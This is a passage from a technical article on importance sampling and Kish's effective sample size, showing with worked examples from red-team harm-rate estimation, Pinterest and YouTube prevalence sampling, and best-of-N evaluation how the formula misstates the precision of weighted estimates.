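The disagreement can be far larger for rarer events. In one of Owen's examples, the aim is to estimate the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. Owen simulated the project 200,000 times with the four tasks on its critical path made four times as long on average, then weighted the results to correct for the change. The estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate. Kish's effective sample size was 7,470, which gives a design effect of 27, but the actual variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of 200,000 unweighted runs. A standard error based on the 7,470 would have been about twice the estimate, or some 180 times too large. Owen used the known-total estimator, which can gain more on rare events than the self-normalised one.

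Neither simulation involves a language model. In both, the event depends in a known way on inputs that the experimenter controls, so it is easy to choose a selection distribution that makes the event common. A classifier's predictions of which prompts will cause harm are a less reliable guide, so the gain from drawing risky prompts more often is likely to be smaller.

### How far to enrich

The even split in the running example was arbitrary. Suppose instead that each of the 2,000 draws comes from the flagged group with some other probability, and that the harm rates stay at 0.1% and 10%. Setting that probability to 5% is the same as uniform sampling.

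| Chance that a draw is flagged | Kish design effect | True design effect | Kish effective sample size | True effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1.14 | 0.40 | 1,753 | 4,949 |
| 34% | 1.37 | 0.36 | 1,455 | 5,563 |
| 50% | 1.81 | 0.40 | 1,105 | 5,052 |
| 80% | 4.52 | 0.83 | 443 | 2,401 |
| 95% | 18.05 | 3.17 | 111 | 631 |

Testers who chose the design with the largest Kish effective sample size would never enrich for flagged prompts. The true effective sample size is largest when about a third of the draws are flagged, and it changes little between 20% and 50%. Above about 84%, enrichment gives a less precise estimate than uniform sampling, because too few ordinary prompts remain to measure their harmful-output rate well. A 95% share is a bad design, as Kish's formula indicates, but the formula overstates the loss by a factor of nearly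 six.

The optimum of about a third agrees with Neyman allocation, an old rule of survey design. Kalton and colleagues note that the best sampling rates for different groups are proportional to the standard deviations of the outcome within them. For a yes-or-no outcome, these are √(h(1 − h)), which is 0.30 for flagged prompts and 0.032 for ordinary ones. Under this rule, testers sample flagged prompts at 9.5 times the rate of ordinary ones, so 33% of the sample is flagged. This applies when testers fix the number of prompts from each group in advance. If they leave the group of each draw to chance, the best share is 34%. The even split sampled flagged prompts at 19 times the rate of ordinary ones, twice the best ratio, but lost only about 10% of the attainable effective sample size.

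#### The best possible selection distribution

A classifier with two categories is a crude guide. The theoretical limit comes from a tester who somehow knows in advance which draws will turn out harmful. Hesterberg gives the selection distribution that minimises the large-sample variance of the self-normalised estimator. It draws each case in proportion to

p × |y − θ|

so it favours outcomes far from the average. For a yes-or-no outcome, harmful cases have total probability θ and distance 1 − θ, while harmless cases have total probability 1 − θ and distance θ. The products are equal, so half of the draws are harmful, however rare harm is in the target distribution.

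The weights follow from dividing p by q. Harmful cases make up θ of the target distribution and half of the sample, which gives them a weight of 2θ, and harmless cases have a weight of 2(1 − θ). Putting these into the two formulas gives

true design effect = 4θ(1 − θ)

Kish design effect = 2 − 4θ(1 − θ)

At a harmful-output rate θ of 0.595%, the true design effect is 0.024 and Kish's is 1.98. The 2,000 draws would be worth about 84,500 uniform ones, but Kish's formula gives 1,012. As the harm becomes rarer, the true design effect falls towards zero and Kish's rises towards 2, so the formula can overstate the variance by an arbitrarily large factor. Even when θ is very small, the true standard error is about 2/√n times θ, or 4.4% of θ for 2,000 draws.

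The variance stays above zero because the self-normalised estimator also needs harmless cases. Without them, its estimate would always be 100%. The known-total estimator does not need them because it divides by n. Its best selection distribution draws only harmful cases, each with weight θ, so every sample gives exactly θ, but computing those weights requires already knowing θ.

When outputs are partly random, these limits are out of reach even if each prompt's harm probability h(x) is known perfectly. They still show the goal of enrichment, which is to give harmful cases a low weight.

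### When harm comes from the prompts drawn less often

Enrichment can also reduce the number of harmful outputs in a sample. If a classifier flags requests that sound dangerous, and developers have trained the model to refuse them, the remaining harm would come mainly from prompts that look ordinary. The last row of the table of four harms shows a mild case, with harmful outputs on 0.62% of ordinary prompts and 0.12% of flagged ones. An evenly split sample of 2,000 would contain about seven harmful outputs, compared with twelve in a uniform sample. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.81, but the true value is 1.88, so the formula's standard error is 2% too small.

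It could not be much more optimistic with these weights. The true design effect is a weighted average of W₁ and W₀, and each of those is an average of individual weights, so the result cannot exceed the largest weight. The same limit holds for outcomes that are not yes-or-no, because replacing every w in E_p[w(y − θ)²] with the largest weight can only increase the total, and what remains is the largest weight times Var_p(y). In a large sample, the true standard error is therefore at most

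√(largest weight / Kish design effect)

times Kish's. In the running example this is √(1.9/1.81), or 1.025. The margin is small because 95% of the traffic already has the largest weight, which leaves Kish's mean close to the maximum. If a few rarely drawn prompts have weights far above the mean, the margin can be wide.

Testers can cap the largest weight when they design the sample. Hesterberg recommends a *defensive mixture*, in which a share λ of the draws comes from the target distribution and the rest from a distribution focused on the rare event. Each prompt's sampling probability q is then at least λ times its target probability p, so no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the large-sample variance of the self-normalised estimate is at most 1/λ times that of uniform sampling. Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the focused distribution was a poor match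 or when one simulation was used to estimate many outcomes.

The even split is a defensive mixture, equivalent to taking about 1,053 of the 2,000 draws from all traffic and 947 from flagged traffic only, since 95% of the 1,053 would be ordinary prompts, or about 1,000. That makes λ 0.526 and the largest possible weight 1.9. In the worst case, the 947 extra draws add no precision, and the estimate has the same variance as one from 1,053 uniform draws, which is 1.9 times the variance with 2,000.

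Hesterberg's smaller simulations show what can happen without this protection. Each of 2,000 repetitions used 40 draws to estimate the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326. One selection distribution was centred at 2.326, so about half of its draws exceeded the threshold. With those draws, the known-total estimator's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 37 times smaller than plain sampling's, while the self-normalised estimator's was 1.7 times larger.

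The yes-or-no formula explains the second result only roughly, because 40 draws are too few for a large-sample formula to be accurate. The weights in that design have no upper limit, and their mean under the target distribution is about 224. Almost all of that mean comes from values below the threshold, which correspond to harmless outputs. The term θW₀ is usually negligible for a rare event, but here it is about 0.01 × 224, or 2.2, which is enough to make the estimator worse than plain sampling. Hesterberg describes the estimator as overreacting to the weights of observations outside the tail of interest.

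When half of the draws came from the original distribution instead, the mean squared error was about 15 times smaller than under plain sampling for the self-normalised estimator and about 19 times smaller for the known-total estimator. The mean weight in this mixture is about 1.65, so Kish's formula would indicate a loss of precision even though both estimators had less error than plain sampling.

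### Spencer's correction for correlated outcomes

Survey statisticians have published corrections for a relation between weights and outcomes, and Spencer's is the best known. It starts from a straight-line regression of the outcome on the probability of drawing each unit:

y = α + βP + ε

Here P is the draw probability, α the intercept, β the slope and ε the residual, the part of the outcome that the line does not fit. Spencer wrote the exact variance of the known-total estimator in terms of this regression and then simplified it to

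design effect ≈ (1 − ρ²)(1 + CV²) + (α/σ)² CV²

where ρ is the correlation between y and P across the target distribution, σ is the standard deviation of y and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. A strong correlation reduces the first term. With no correlation, α equals the mean of y, and the formula becomes the one for haphazard weights.

For the running example, the draw probability of a prompt relative to its frequency in traffic is 1/w, which is 0.526 for ordinary prompts and 10 for flagged ones. The regression line passes exactly through the two groups' harm rates and has an intercept of −0.0045. The correlation is 0.28, so ρ² is 0.079, and

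design effect ≈ 0.921 × 1.81 + 0.003 = 1.67

The known-total estimator has an exact design effect for a yes-or-no outcome. Its variance times n is E_q[w²y²] − θ², which equals θW₁ − θ², and dividing by θ(1 − θ) gives

true design effect = (W₁ − θ) / (1 − θ) = 0.384

Spencer's correction therefore removes only a tenth of the gap between Kish's 1.81 and the true design effect. It would do little better if all the harm came from flagged prompts, giving 1.61 when the true design effect was 0.095.

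The problem is that Spencer's approximation drops two terms from the exact variance by assuming that the weights have negligible correlation with both the residuals and the *squared* residuals. In the running example, the first correlation is exactly zero because the line fits both group means, but the second is far from zero. The residual variance is 0.09 among flagged prompts and 0.001 among ordinary ones, so flagged prompts account for 83% of the total residual variance despite being 5% of the traffic. Spencer's approximation in effect multiplies that total by the average weight of 1.81, even though most of it comes from flagged prompts, which have a weight of 0.1.

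A referee of Spencer's article had already found the two conditions unnatural in a regression on P rather than on the weights. Spencer answered that both would hold if the residuals were independent of P. Independence may be reasonable for some continuous measurements, but not for a yes-or-no outcome whose rate changes with P, because its variance normally changes with P too.

A better score also cannot help much through ρ². Flagged prompts in the example are 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a harmful output, but only 10% of them do, so the flag explains just 8% of the variance in individual outcomes. This kind of correction works better in cases like Zipf and Valliant's example, where hospital size predicts spending fairly well.

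#### Means and totals

Inho Park and Hyunshik Lee extended Spencer's formula from totals to weighted means, which correspond to the self-normalised estimator, and summarised the result in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2002). Their version is

design effect ≈ (1 − ρ²)(1 + CV²) + (ρ/CV_P)² CV²

where CV_P is the coefficient of variation of the draw probabilities. When ρ is zero it reduces to Kish's formula. In the running example CV_P is 2.06 and the formula gives 1.68, against a true value of 0.396. It fails for the same reason as Spencer's, since it also leaves out the relation between weights and squared residuals.

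Park and Lee were mainly concerned with a different error, the belief that an estimated mean and an estimated total have the same design effect. They describe this as a common misconception in a longer article in Statistique Canada's *Techniques d'enquête* (2004). The total often has a much larger design effect than the mean. By the rule in their earlier article, the total has the larger design effect when 2ρ × CV_y is at most CV_P, where CV_y is the standard deviation of the outcome divided by its mean.

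When enrichment for a rare harm succeeds, the known-total estimator becomes the more precise of the two, reversing the usual order. CV_y is about 1/√θ, or 13 in the running example, so 2ρ × CV_y is 7.3, well above the 2.06 for the draw probabilities. The design effect is 0.384 with the known-total estimator and 0.396 with the other. Hesterberg likewise recommends the known-total estimator for small probabilities and finds it unacceptable for most other quantities. In the oil simulation with seven shifted distributions, it was 55 times as efficient as plain sampling for the probability of a shortage but only 0.07 times as efficient for the December inventory. An inventory is seldom close to zero, so the estimate moves with the random sum of the weights. In the running example, where the harmful-output rate is below 1%, the choice of estimator changes the standard error by less than 2%, while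 using Kish's formula instead of the correct variance changes it by a factor of two.

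## The effective sample size as a planning and monitoring tool

In the running example, Kish's formula gave a standard error twice the correct size. Testers also use the effective sample size to choose between sampling designs before they pay for labels and to detect problems while a test runs. These uses require less accuracy than an error bar, which needs roughly the right width. For planning, the effective sample size only has to rank the better designs first, and for monitoring, it only has to fall when something goes wrong.

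Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that offers evidence on all three uses, because its dashboards show Kish's effective sample size next to a confidence interval computed separately, from the outcomes.

### How Pinterest samples posts

The system estimates what fraction of a day's views went to posts that broke a given policy. It samples posts rather than prompts, and each post either breaks the policy or doesn't, so nothing corresponds to the randomness of a language model's outputs. Otherwise the problem resembles red-team testing, because violations are rare and a classifier gives every post a risk score.

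The target distribution gives each post a probability proportional to its views. The system draws posts with probability proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky posts, and ε is a tiny constant that gives every post some chance of being drawn. If two posts have the same number of views, the system draws one with a score of 0.8 four times as often as one with a score of 0.2 when γ is 1, 16 times as often when γ is 2, and 256 times as often when γ is 4. Pinterest uses an exponent of 1 in production. A language model labels the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy area.

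Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so the detailed evidence comes from a simulation. Dobi and colleagues generated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the policy. Most posts had between 1 and 10 views, a few had very many, and violating posts received 0.482% of all views. Scores averaged 0.2 for harmless posts and 0.8 for violating ones. For each exponent, Dobi and colleagues drew 10,000 posts, computed the self-normalised estimate, and repeated this 500 times. The interval width was the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 500 estimates, which measures the actual spread without relying on a variance formula.

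### Error bars and the choice of exponent

The table gives widths relative to an exponent of 0. The violating share at exponent 2 is a calculation from the simulation's score distributions.

| Exponent γ | Violating share of sample | Kish effective sample size | Measured width | Width implied by Kish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4,300 | 0.54 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 5% | 800 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
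| 4 | 20% | about 100 | 1.6 | about 10 |

Raising the exponent from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about a further 15%. At 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. At exponent 0 all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws. At exponent 2 it is 8% of the draws, so Kish's formula predicts an interval 1/√0.08, or about 3.5, times as wide as at exponent 0. The interval was actually less than half as wide, so error bars based on the formula would overstate its width by a factor of more than seven.

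A design effect that uses the outcomes predicts the interval's width much more accurately. At exponent 1, the simulation's score distributions imply that violating posts have a mean weight of 0.26 and harmless posts a mean weight of 2.6. The true design effect is then about 0.28, which makes the interval 48% narrower than at exponent 0, close to the measured 46%.

Kish's effective sample size ranks the exponents 0, 1, 2, 4 from best to worst, but the measured order is 2, 1, 0, 4, so it is right only in placing 4 last. Choosing the design with the most violating posts would select exponent 4, where a sample contains about 2,000 of them but the estimate is least precise.

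### Why an exponent of 4 fails

The problem at exponent 4 comes from harmless posts with scores near zero. The system rarely draws them, but when it does, one post can have a weight of up to about 11,500 in a sample whose weights should add up to 10,000. Most samples miss these posts, which makes the sample's total weight too small and its estimate too high. Over the 500 trials, the estimates averaged 7.5% above the true rate. Up to exponent 2, the average error was below 1%.

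Exponent 2 has a milder form of the same risk. Under the simulation's score distributions, about one sample in 650 would include a harmless post with a score below 0.003, and that post alone would lower the estimate by more than a third. An interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles does not show errors this rare.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) proposes diagnosing this kind of problem by estimating k, a number that describes how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. The weights have finite variance when k is below 0.5, and both the estimates and their standard errors are unreliable when k is above 0.7. Between those values, the paper's method of smoothing the largest weights still works in practice. For Pinterest's simulated scores, ignoring ε, k equals γ/(γ + 1.5), which is 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73 at exponents 1, 2 and 4. These values separate the usable designs from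 the failed one better than effective sample size, which falls steadily.

Infinite variance in the weights also makes a pilot study misleading. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that Kish's effective sample size then grows more slowly than the number of draws. At exponent 2, this result implies that 16 times as many draws would give only about eight times the effective sample size, at least until the samples are large enough for ε to limit the weights. Testers who apply a pilot's 8% ratio to a much larger sample would overestimate its effective sample size.

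#### Capping weights instead of lowering the exponent

One way to make exponent 4 work in the simulation is to increase ε. Pinterest's design is already a defensive mixture, because ε adds some draws in proportion to views alone, but at exponent 4 those draws make up less than 0.01% of the sample. Raising their share to 10% would cap the weights at 10. By the design-effect formula for yes-or-no outcomes, the interval would then be about 0.29 times as wide as at exponent 0, narrower than any in the table. Kish's effective sample size would be about 1,800, less than half its value at exponent 1.

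The other change is to use the known-total estimator, if the logs include the day's total views. The interval at exponent 4 would then be about 0.22 times as wide as at exponent 0.

Recent theory supports the second change. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) starts from a theorem by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis on how many draws are needed to estimate a rare event accurately. The threshold is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the selection distribution and the target distribution *restricted to the rare event*. In the running example, e^D is about 27 for the even split and 168 for uniform sampling, and testers need many more draws than that in both cases. The calculation does not use the weights of prompts with harmless outputs.

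Both improvements depend on the simulation's very good classifier. Fewer than one in 5,000 violating posts scores below 0.2, while more than half of harmless posts do. A real classifier would miss more violations, and each missed violation would have a large weight under either estimator.

### The tuning rule and its planning formula

Dobi and colleagues recommend a procedure for setting up a new policy area. Analysts first decide how large a change they need to detect and convert this into a target half-width for the daily interval. They then convert the half-width into a minimum effective sample size with the approximation

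half-width ≈ 1.96 × √(θ / effective sample size)

After a pilot at exponents 0 and 1, the researchers raise the exponent to get as many violating posts as possible while keeping Kish's effective sample size above the minimum. They stop at the smallest exponent that yields enough violating posts.

Dobi and colleagues offer the approximation for rare violations and weights that are "not too variable", but the second condition is hard to reconcile with deliberate oversampling. For an interval of ±0.1 percentage points around the simulated rate of 0.482%, the formula requires an effective sample size of about 18,500, which means about 43,000 labels at exponent 1. In the simulation, 10,000 labels at that exponent gave roughly ±0.07 points, so about 5,400 would have been enough, an eighth of the number from the formula.

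With a budget of 10,000 labels, no exponent would meet the floor, because Kish's effective sample size can't exceed the number of draws. With 20,000 labels, an exponent of 0.25 would meet it but one of 0.5 would not, even though the best exponents in the sweep were 1 and 2. The floor rules out good designs because its minimum comes from using Kish's formula as an error bar.

Pinterest's production figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. In one policy area, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% change in the violation rate between two weeks, which requires a daily half-width of about 6.5% of the rate. Under the planning formula, an effective sample size of at most 10,000 can give that half-width only if the violation rate is at least 8%. If the rate is lower, the estimate must be more precise than the formula allows.

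YouTube's procedure, described in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), chooses the selection distribution that minimises the variance of the known-total estimator, without using an effective sample size. It samples each video in proportion to its target probability times the square root of its risk, where risk is the share of videos with the same score that break the policy. In the running example, flagged prompts are 100 times as risky as ordinary ones, so this rule samples them at ten times the rate. They then make up about 34% of the draws, which is also the best share in the earlier comparison of designs.

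Sampling in proportion to the risk itself, rather than its square root, would make 84% of the draws flagged and give the known-total estimator the same variance as uniform sampling. The two variances are equal for any set of risks, because every weight is then θ divided by the risk, and the mean weight behind harmful outputs is exactly 1.

Liu reports that combining this approach with an adjustment for the number of draws at each score level yielded more than three times as many violating videos in the sample and intervals more than 30% narrower. The approach's weakness is that it needs a good estimate of risk at every score. Past samples contain few violations at low scores, so analysts may estimate the risk there as zero and stop sampling those videos.

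### When the score gets worse

A warning sign should change if the classifier stops recognising harmful cases. Dobi and colleagues tested this by replacing the simulated posts' scores with ones that separated the two groups less well, while leaving the labels and views unchanged. They used an exponent of 1 and 10,000 draws per sample.

| Classifier | Violating share of sample | Kish effective sample size / draws | Interval width |
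|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Moderately degraded | 1.2% | 0.43 | 1.27 |
| Severely degraded | 0.8% | 0.49 | 1.63 |

The intervals widened by 27% and 63%, but Kish's number did not change in the first case and rose slightly in the second, wrongly implying that the severely degraded classifier had made the estimate about 6% more precise. Kish's number depends mainly on the weights of harmless posts, and their spread hardly changed. The mean weight of violating posts rose from 0.26 to 0.46 and then 0.76, because more of them now had low scores. The design-effect formula, applied to these mean weights, predicts intervals 31% and 67% wider, close to what Dobi and colleagues measured.

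Pinterest's dashboards therefore track the number of violating posts as well as the effective sample size. When the classifier changes, analysts check that estimates computed with the old and new scores agree within sampling error. They sometimes include an estimate with exponent 0 in the comparison. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies a similar check to language models, although it reweights the outputs to a fixed query, not the prompts. For most queries in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 weighted outputs gave about the same estimated probability of harm as 10,000 unweighted ones.

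Classifiers can degrade because people adapt to them. Liu warns that uploaders may learn to post videos that the classifier scores as safe, and attackers could do the same with prompts. In a demonstration included with Facebook's archived tool *ml_sampler*, sampling in proportion to the score gave the narrowest error bars with a good classifier, but the variance increased when the classifier got worse. Drawing about equally from all score levels was a safer compromise.

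A low effective sample size is more informative than a high one, though still not conclusive. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) calls a low value "a symptom of malfunctioning" and adds that a high value doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Owen's software project, the first design stretched all ten tasks, and its low value did reflect a real problem. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single simulated project held 43% of the weight. The final design stretched only the four critical tasks. Its effective sample size was also low, at 7,470 out of 200,000 (under 4%), yet the estimate was excellent.

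With Pinterest's sweep included, there are two good designs, with effective sample sizes of 800 and 7,470, and two bad ones, with about 100 and 5. An alarm threshold of a few hundred would have separated the good designs from the bad. Four cases are too few to establish a threshold, but the planning formula's 18,500 would have ruled out all four.

### What a floor protects

Minimum effective sample sizes make more sense in the surveys where they originated. The European Social Survey, for example, asks the same people many questions, so its planners can't design the sample around just one. It requires each country to reach an effective sample size of 1,500, or 800 if its survey population is below two million. Under the *ESS3 sampling guidelines* (European Social Survey, 2023), planners multiply the required figure by a predicted design effect to get the number of interviews, then divide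 by the expected response and eligibility rates. A country with a design effect of 1.5 and a 70% response rate would need 2,250 interviews and would have to approach at least 3,214 people. Guidelines for a later round (European Social Survey, 2022) still cover how to predict the part of the design effect that comes from unequal selection.

Pinterest has a similar reason to keep a floor, because it uses one daily sample for many breakdowns, such as by country or content age. Suppose analysts also wanted to estimate the share of views that went to posts containing a face. If the true share were 50% and unrelated to risk scores, Kish's formula would be correct. With 10,000 draws, the interval would be about ±1 point at exponent 0 and ±3.5 points at exponent 2, even though exponent 2 is better for measuring violations.

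Agapiou and colleagues show that, for large samples, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimator is at most about 4 divided by the effective sample size, for every outcome between −1 and 1. A yes-or-no outcome has half that range, so its typical error is at most about one divided by the square root of the effective sample size. In the running example, the effective sample size is 1,105, so the typical error is at most about 3 percentage points for any harm on the list. This bound is useful for a harm with a rate near 50% but almost useless for one with a rate of 0.6%.

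Researchers who train language models use the effective sample size in much the same way. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) monitors it during reinforcement learning on outputs from an older version of the model. Each answer's weight is a product of ratios, one per token, so small differences multiply and a few answers can dominate an update. The paper converts the effective sample size into a variance only under conditions such as a weak correlation between the weights and the quantity being averaged.

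Testers who measure a dozen harms and also the quality of ordinary answers have good reason to set a minimum effective sample size. They can derive it from the precision they need for outcomes unrelated to the risk score. For example, estimating a rate near 50% to within ±5 points takes an effective sample size of about 385. The even split in the running example has 1,105, well above that minimum. For the harms that the score predicts, testers would choose the design by its variance, estimated from pilot labels. The pilot's interval is not reliable enough to use alone, because it can be too narrow when few harmful outputs come from low-risk prompts. In a simulation by Liu with 1,000 draws, samples with no violations from the low-risk group had standard errors 40% too small on average.

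## Known weights that still vary from sample to sample

When testers toss a coin for each draw, the weighting rule is fixed but the mix of weights varies from sample to sample, which violates Kish's first premise of constant weights. This usually adds very little uncertainty. The added uncertainty becomes serious when some prompts have very large weights and testers draw them so rarely that a sample may contain none.

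### Fixed and random group counts

Testers can remove this randomness by *stratifying*, which means deciding in advance how many prompts to take from each group. With exactly 1,000 prompts from each, only the outputs within each group vary, and the variance of the estimate is

0.95² × 0.000999/1,000 + 0.05² × 0.09/1,000 = 1.127 × 10⁻⁶

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.106 percentage points. It was 0.108 points when a coin toss chose the group for each draw, so the random mix of groups accounts for about 4% of the variance in that case. This share is small because harm is rare in both groups. A group with harm rate h has a variance of about h, while the random mix adds terms of order h², which are much smaller.

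Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.81 for an even split, whether the testers planned the split or got it by chance, so it doesn't reflect any gain from fixing the counts. Fixing the counts made the estimate about seven times as efficient in the three-bump experiment by Elvira and colleagues, but the gain is much smaller for a rare harm.

### Conditioning on the observed weights

A tester who happens to get 1,020 ordinary and 980 flagged prompts can calculate the estimate's variance over all repetitions of the sampling, or only over those with this same split. The second is the *conditional* variance. Many statisticians prefer it because the split provides no information about the harm rates, and samples with other splits seem irrelevant to the accuracy of this estimate.

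Given the 1,020 to 980 split, the self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 0.105 points and averages 0.577%. This is 0.018 points below the true 0.595% because the sample has too many ordinary prompts. The estimate therefore has a conditional bias, although it has almost no bias over all repetitions. Its unconditional variance is the average conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional averages, or about (1.127 + 0.044) × 10⁻⁶. *Conditional inference in survey sampling* (Rao, 1985) examines both the conditional bias and the conditional variance of estimators, using examples with random sample sizes.

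Conditioning on the observed weights satisfies Kish's first premise, that the weights are constants, because the repeated samples then all have those same weights. The formula also requires the outcomes to have equal variance, which conditioning does not ensure. The estimate's average over those samples may also differ from θ.

When testers know each group's share of the traffic, they can correct the conditional bias by *post-stratification*, which means estimating the two harm rates separately and combining them in the known proportions. If the 1,020 ordinary prompts give one harmful output and the 980 flagged ones give 98, the estimate is 0.95 × 1/1,020 + 0.05 × 98/980 = 0.593%, compared with 0.575% from the self-normalised estimator. The method needs at least one prompt from every group, which a sample may not include.

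### A group missing from the sample

Suppose a classifier handles one language badly and gives almost every request in it a score near zero. These requests make up 2% of the traffic, and the model gives harmful outputs to 20% of them. The test draws them with a probability of only 0.0002 per draw, so each has weight 0.02/0.0002 = 100. The other 98% of the traffic has a harm rate of 0.2% and a weight of 0.98/0.9998, or about 0.98. The harmful-output rate is

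θ = 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00596, or 0.596%,

and two thirds of it comes from the one language.

A test with 2,000 draws contains 0.4 requests in that language on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9998²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.67. All the weights in such a sample equal 0.98, so their coefficient of variation is zero and Kish's design effect is exactly 1. Computed from the two distributions instead of the sample, Kish's design effect is the mean weight over the traffic:

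0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 2.96

The true design effect is much larger again, because it depends mainly on the mean weight behind harmful outputs:

W₁ = (0.004 × 100 + 0.00196 × 0.98) / 0.00596 = 67.4

The mean weight behind harmless outputs, W₀, is 2.57, so the true design effect is 0.99404 × 67.4 + 0.00596 × 2.57, or about 67. The 2,000 draws therefore give about as much precision as 30 uniform ones. The formula assumes a large sample, which 0.4 expected draws is not, but the exact design effect for the known-total estimator is almost the same, at 68. That estimator's standard error is 1.4 percentage points, more than twice the rate it estimates.

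The table shows what testers would see with the self-normalised estimator, if the other prompts gave their expected four harmful outputs.

| Draws from the group | Share of samples | Kish design effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1.0 | 0.20% |
| One, with a harmless output | 21% | 5.6 | 0.19% |
| One, with a harmful output | 5% | 5.6 | 5.0% |
| Two or more | 6% | 9.4 or more | about 0.2%, or above 4% |

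The estimate is roughly right on average, but estimates from individual samples are either far too low or far too high. In the most common case, the testers would report 0.20% with a standard error of 0.10 points, and the 95% interval would end at 0.40%, below the true rate θ of 0.596%. A sample without the group would need at least seven harmful outputs from the other prompts for its interval to reach θ, which happens about 11% of the time. Over all samples, fewer than a quarter of the intervals based on Kish's formula would contain θ.

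Among samples that miss the group, the design effect of 1 is correct. The estimate varies across these samples with a standard error of 0.10 points, but it is centered on 0.20%, which is 0.4 points below the true rate. The design effect doesn't reflect this conditional bias, and the outcomes in the sample don't reveal it either. A standard error computed from the labels would also be 0.10 points.

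Stratification would have exposed the problem during planning, because testers can't assign 0.4 of a draw to a group. A defensive mixture would also help, and testers wouldn't need to identify the group to use it. If a tenth of the draws came from all traffic, the largest weight would fall from 100 to about 9 and the chance of missing the group from 67% to 1.3%. The true design effect would be 6.4, a tenth of its previous value but still worse than under uniform sampling, since this test has no enrichment to compensate.

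#### Prompts the test can never draw

If the test cannot draw prompts in the language at all, the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.20%, the harm rate of the remaining prompts. More data makes the result more misleading, because the interval narrows around this wrong value. With 200,000 draws, the standard error would be 0.01 points and the 95% interval about 0.18% to 0.22%. No variance formula can account for the missing 0.4 points, because every repetition leaves out the same prompts.

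The average weight should be 1, and a lower value can indicate that the test omits part of the target distribution. Here the average is 0.98 in every sample because the test omits 2% of that distribution. Kish's formula and the self-normalised estimator both divide by the total weight, so neither reflects the shortfall. Checking the average requires properly scaled weights and works best when they vary little, because chance variation can otherwise hide a 2% shortfall. The check also measures only how much traffic is missing, and a small share of traffic may contain most of the harm.

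### When the heavy weights do appear

Kish's effective sample size is more informative if the sample contains enough of the heavily weighted cases. An example is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring model picks the best. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a log with only one graded answer for each of 3,973 school maths problems to estimate how often the chosen answer would be correct.

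An answer's weight here is the probability that best-of-N selection returns it, divided by the probability that the model writes it in a single draw. If a share F of the model's answers to the same problem score no higher, and there are no ties, the weight is N × F^(N−1). With N = 256, the weight is 256 for an answer at the top, about 20 for one at the 99th percentile, and almost zero for one at the median.

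With N = 1, every weight is equal and the effective sample size is the full 3,973. It was about 25 with N = 256 and about 10 with N = 512, where only 0.5% of the problems had any weight. The figure for N = 256 is close to the theoretical value of 31, which follows from an average squared weight of N²/(2N − 1), or about 128. Schweisthal and colleagues estimated each answer's rank from 511 others, which makes the weights somewhat more uneven.

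At N = 256, the 95% intervals from the purely weighted estimator, which divides by the number of problems, contained the true accuracy in 92% to 95% of 500 repetitions, depending on the models. But at ±31 to ±37 percentage points, the intervals were too wide to be of much use. Kish's effective sample size of 25 would have given about ±16 to ±19 points for an accuracy between 60% and 80%. Kish's formula applies to the self-normalised estimator, and the purely weighted estimator is much less precise for common outcomes such as correct answers.

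Schweisthal and colleagues also tested a *doubly robust* estimator, which predicts the accuracy first and uses the weights only to correct errors in the predictions. Its intervals were much narrower, but they contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of repetitions. The researchers attribute this to the increasingly extreme weights. As in the missing-language example, a likely mechanism is that large prediction errors on heavily weighted answers are rare, so many samples contain too few of them to show how much the estimate varies.

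### Infinite variance and the Pareto tail index

Weights can also be so uneven that their variance is infinite. Suppose conversation lengths in the traffic have an exponential distribution, and the test draws lengths from another exponential distribution that favours short conversations. The weights then grow without limit as conversations get longer. If the test's probabilities fall more than twice as fast with length as the traffic's do, the variance of the weights is infinite, and Kish's design effect rises without limit as the sample grows.

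A log of real prompts is finite, so if the test can draw every prompt in it, the weights have a maximum and the variance is finite. This may not help much in practice because, according to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, the estimate behaves as if the weights had no limit when the largest possible weight is far above any in the sample. In one of its examples, the target and selection distributions are both bell-shaped, with slightly different tails, in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights are always bounded, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷. Even in 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had non-negligible weight.

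*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that an estimate's average absolute error can be moderate even when its variance, and therefore its mean squared error, is infinite. In that case the standard error is meaningless, because it estimates an infinite quantity from a finite sample.

The diagnostic in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* uses the largest weights in the sample to assess how the unseen weights might behave.

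1. Take the M largest weights out of n, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n. For 2,000 draws, M is 134.
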